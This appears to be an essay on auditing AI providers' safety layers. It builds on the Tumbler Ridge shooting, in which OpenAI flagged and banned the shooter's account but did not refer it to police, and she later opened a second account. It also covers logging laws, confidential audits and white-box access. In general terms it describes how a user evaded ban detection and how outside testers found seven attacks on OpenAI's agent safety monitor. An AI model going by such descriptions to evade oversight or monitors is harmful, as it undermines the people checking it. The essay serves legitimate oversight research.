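On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged one of her accounts in June 2025. The company banned the account but did not tell the police.

OpenAI identified the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account through both automated tools and human investigations, which look for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to its statement in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC writes that the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI considered referring the user to the police but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold, according to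 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. That threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026)). CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the shooter had got past OpenAI's systems for stopping banned users from opening new accounts, and that the company found her second account only after the police had named her.

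Canadian ministers called OpenAI's representatives to a meeting in Ottawa later that month and afterwards described the meeting as "disappointing". Two days after the meeting, OpenAI wrote that it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account now (*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*). It also promised further steps to address the government's concerns (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026)).

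If OpenAI had issued cryptographic proofs for everything its safety layer did in June 2025, they could have shown that the classifier ran and flagged the conversations, and that the ban took effect on that account. If OpenAI had also committed to its referral rule, a signed record could have shown that reviewers applied the rule and decided against calling the police. All of this evidence could have been valid without anyone telling the police about the account. In February 2026, the same facts led to a different answer on whether to refer the case because OpenAI had changed the rule.

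To judge whether the old threshold was reasonable, someone would have to read a sample of the flagged conversations, including those of people who never hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers ban 1,000 accounts a year over violent content, and a strict rule refers 20 to the police while a looser one refers 300. The looser rule might catch one more dangerous person, but it could also send the police to hundreds of novelists, gamers and angry teenagers. An auditor can't tell from receipts which of the extra 280 people are dangerous.

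The proof drill that The Regulatory Review describes would suit this case better than a cryptographic proof. The file would contain the flagged text, the referral threshold in force that day, the names of the people responsible for the review, and the approval record for any later change to the threshold. Bouzoukas would treat a missing file as a weakness to fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing.

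The second account is an unusual coverage problem, because a log could contain every request from both accounts and still not show that one person was behind them. A provider can connect accounts only if it keeps identifying details such as phone numbers or payment data, which the private inference services described earlier try not to keep.

### What the law requires companies to record and delete

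The shooting would not have qualified as a catastrophe under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Canadian police counted eight people killed and about 25 injured. The American state laws mostly concern rare disasters on the scale defined in SB 53, while the European laws deal with records and personal data more generally.

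| Law | Main duties | Start | May an outside auditor see users' text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | August 2026 in the original Act; December 2027 under a delay the Commission proposed in 2025, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Authorities can request the logs |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Use no more personal data than necessary, and delete it when it is no longer needed | 2018 | Data protection authorities can; others need a legal basis |
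| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days | January 2026 | It requires no outside audit |
| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework, and reports of incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | It requires no outside audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | Audits from 2028 | Depends on which claims the audit covers |

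The AI Act's logging duty covers high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but not ordinary chatbots. A high-risk system has to record events that help identify risks and monitor its operation, but for most uses the Act doesn't explicitly require the log to contain the full input. A provider could therefore build part of the log from receipts with salted commitments. But if a rejected applicant complained, the authority would probably want to see what the system had read about her.

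Under the GDPR, cryptographic proofs are attractive mainly because they avoid disclosing data. If an auditor can use a proof to confirm that a filter ran, giving her a million prompts for the same purpose is harder to justify. The regulation also requires companies to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't prescribe the form of the evidence. Salted commitments can still count as personal data while the provider holds the prompts and the salts, so using them doesn't exempt the provider from the GDPR.

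California bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its own framework, which may be the state's most relevant rule for safety layers. If the framework promises that a classifier screens all traffic but a fifth of the servers don't run it, the company could face legal trouble. The state could use committed logs as evidence, but nobody has to create them. The company may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must keep the unredacted versions for five years.

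An auditor in Illinois could check much of a company's framework from version records, staff interviews and test results. A promise about all traffic would be harder to check, but with a proof she might not have to read users' messages. She would still have to judge whether the proved statement matches the promise, and find someone competent to examine the proof system.

Since 2017, the US Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person certify that a copy of electronic data is genuine, typically by comparing hashes, the simplest of these tools. Judges are much less familiar with zero-knowledge proofs about classifiers, and would almost certainly want an expert to explain what such a proof does and doesn't establish.

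### Auditors who sign confidentiality agreements

Some outsiders see material that the public doesn't, usually under a contract with the provider. In 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning traces and answered a list of questions about how it had trained and tested the model. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report before publication.

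The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent the same year. Its testers could read the safety monitor's chain of thought and the text of its policies, and they found seven attacks that worked across many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI reported the number of attacks and said it had fixed them, but did not explain how they worked. The public could learn that an outsider had found serious weaknesses, but had to trust OpenAI and the institute that these had been fixed.

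These reviews exposed few, if any, user conversations, because the testers wrote the prompts themselves. When METR studied real conversations with Claude in 2026, it received only the cluster descriptions and counts from Anthropic Insights. A provider can grant access to a model's reasoning without granting access to users' text, or the reverse.

A company can also set up an internal audit team that reports to its board. A team made up only of employees isn't an auditor in the sense used here, but the company can bring in outside specialists. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three subjects for such audits. Tests of the model and its classifiers give the most direct evidence about dangerous behaviour, but their results go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. Checks on the surrounding systems,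 such as logging and incident response, stay valid for longer and rely less on scarce AI specialists. Reviews of governance, such as who may override a safety decision, stay valid longest and disrupt product releases least.

In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance extended beyond particular technical claims to a company's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework. The referral decision in the Tumbler Ridge case was a matter of governance or compliance, and testing the classifier would have found nothing wrong.

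More access makes the auditor's conclusions more reliable but creates more ways for secrets to leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest different levels of access for different auditors, clean rooms that sensitive files can't leave, and limits on how long and how fast auditors can look through them. They also point out that an outsourced team raises fewer doubts about independence but more about security. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lets the company decide whether to outsource, but requires it to make someone responsible for assuring the board that its risk management is adequate.

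*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes that outside auditors get deep, secure access to non-public information and check companies' safety and security claims against it. It defines four assurance levels so that readers can tell how much work an audit involved. The lowest level covers audits of particular systems over a limited period. The highest requires continuous verification that holds up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

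A contracted reviewer who relies on documents and interviews can't reach that highest level, because the provider chooses what to show her. Commitments, attested hardware and an independent count of requests would be most useful here, because they would give her evidence the provider can't easily fake. The lower levels need much less equipment, so a provider could start with a reviewer in a clean room this year and add proofs for specific claims as they become practical.

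### How much access is enough?

Most outside testers have only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and co-authors, argues that this isn't enough. With white-box access to the weights and activations, auditors can search for attacks far more efficiently, examine the parts of a system separately, and retrain a model to see which abilities its safety training has only hidden. The paper also argues that auditors should see documentation, code and training data.

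Tlaie and Farrell (2025) make a similar case more bluntly in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, writing that black-box testing mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. A model may also behave differently from one product to the next, so a tester who sees only one product can miss a dangerous ability that examining the model's internal workings might reveal.

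Tests of OpenAI's safeguards support this argument. The institute's testers had information that ordinary attackers don't have, and OpenAI later reported that similar access made weaknesses in GPT-6 Astra considerably easier to find. An auditor with only a few weeks can't match the thousands of people who will attack a filter after its release, but inside information makes up for some of the difference.

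Security is the most serious objection. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any safety layer, and every additional auditor is another person to bribe or hack. Tlaie and Farrell list theft, manipulation and leaks of data among the risks of remote evaluations, and count states among the likely attackers. They would prefer auditors to work on the company's premises but consider this unfeasible for now, so they propose combining secure enclaves, differential privacy, legal agreements and other safeguards.

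De facto white-box access is a compromise between black-box and full white-box access. The auditor can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters, which removes the easiest way to steal it. The provider would still have to limit the results an auditor can export, because with unlimited exports the auditor might gradually reconstruct part of the model or leave with a working attack.

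Privacy is a serious objection only when an auditor asks for activations or logs from real traffic. If she examines only the activations that her own test prompts produce, she learns nothing about users' conversations, though she may see personal data that the model memorised in training.

Critics of mandatory audits also point out that there aren't yet enough qualified auditors or secure facilities. Tlaie and Farrell accept this but worry that today's narrow practices will become the standard if governments wait. They suggest starting with the most advanced models and the riskiest uses.

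Casper and co-authors are right about the quality claim, at least where a missed attack could kill many people. White-box access helps much less with the execution and coverage claims. An auditor could study every weight of version 7 and still not know whether the provider ran it on last Tuesday's requests. To find out, she needs receipts, an outside count and some form of proof, none of which requires access to the weights. An auditor reviewing the Tumbler Ridge referral would instead need access to the flagged conversations, the written threshold and the people who applied it.
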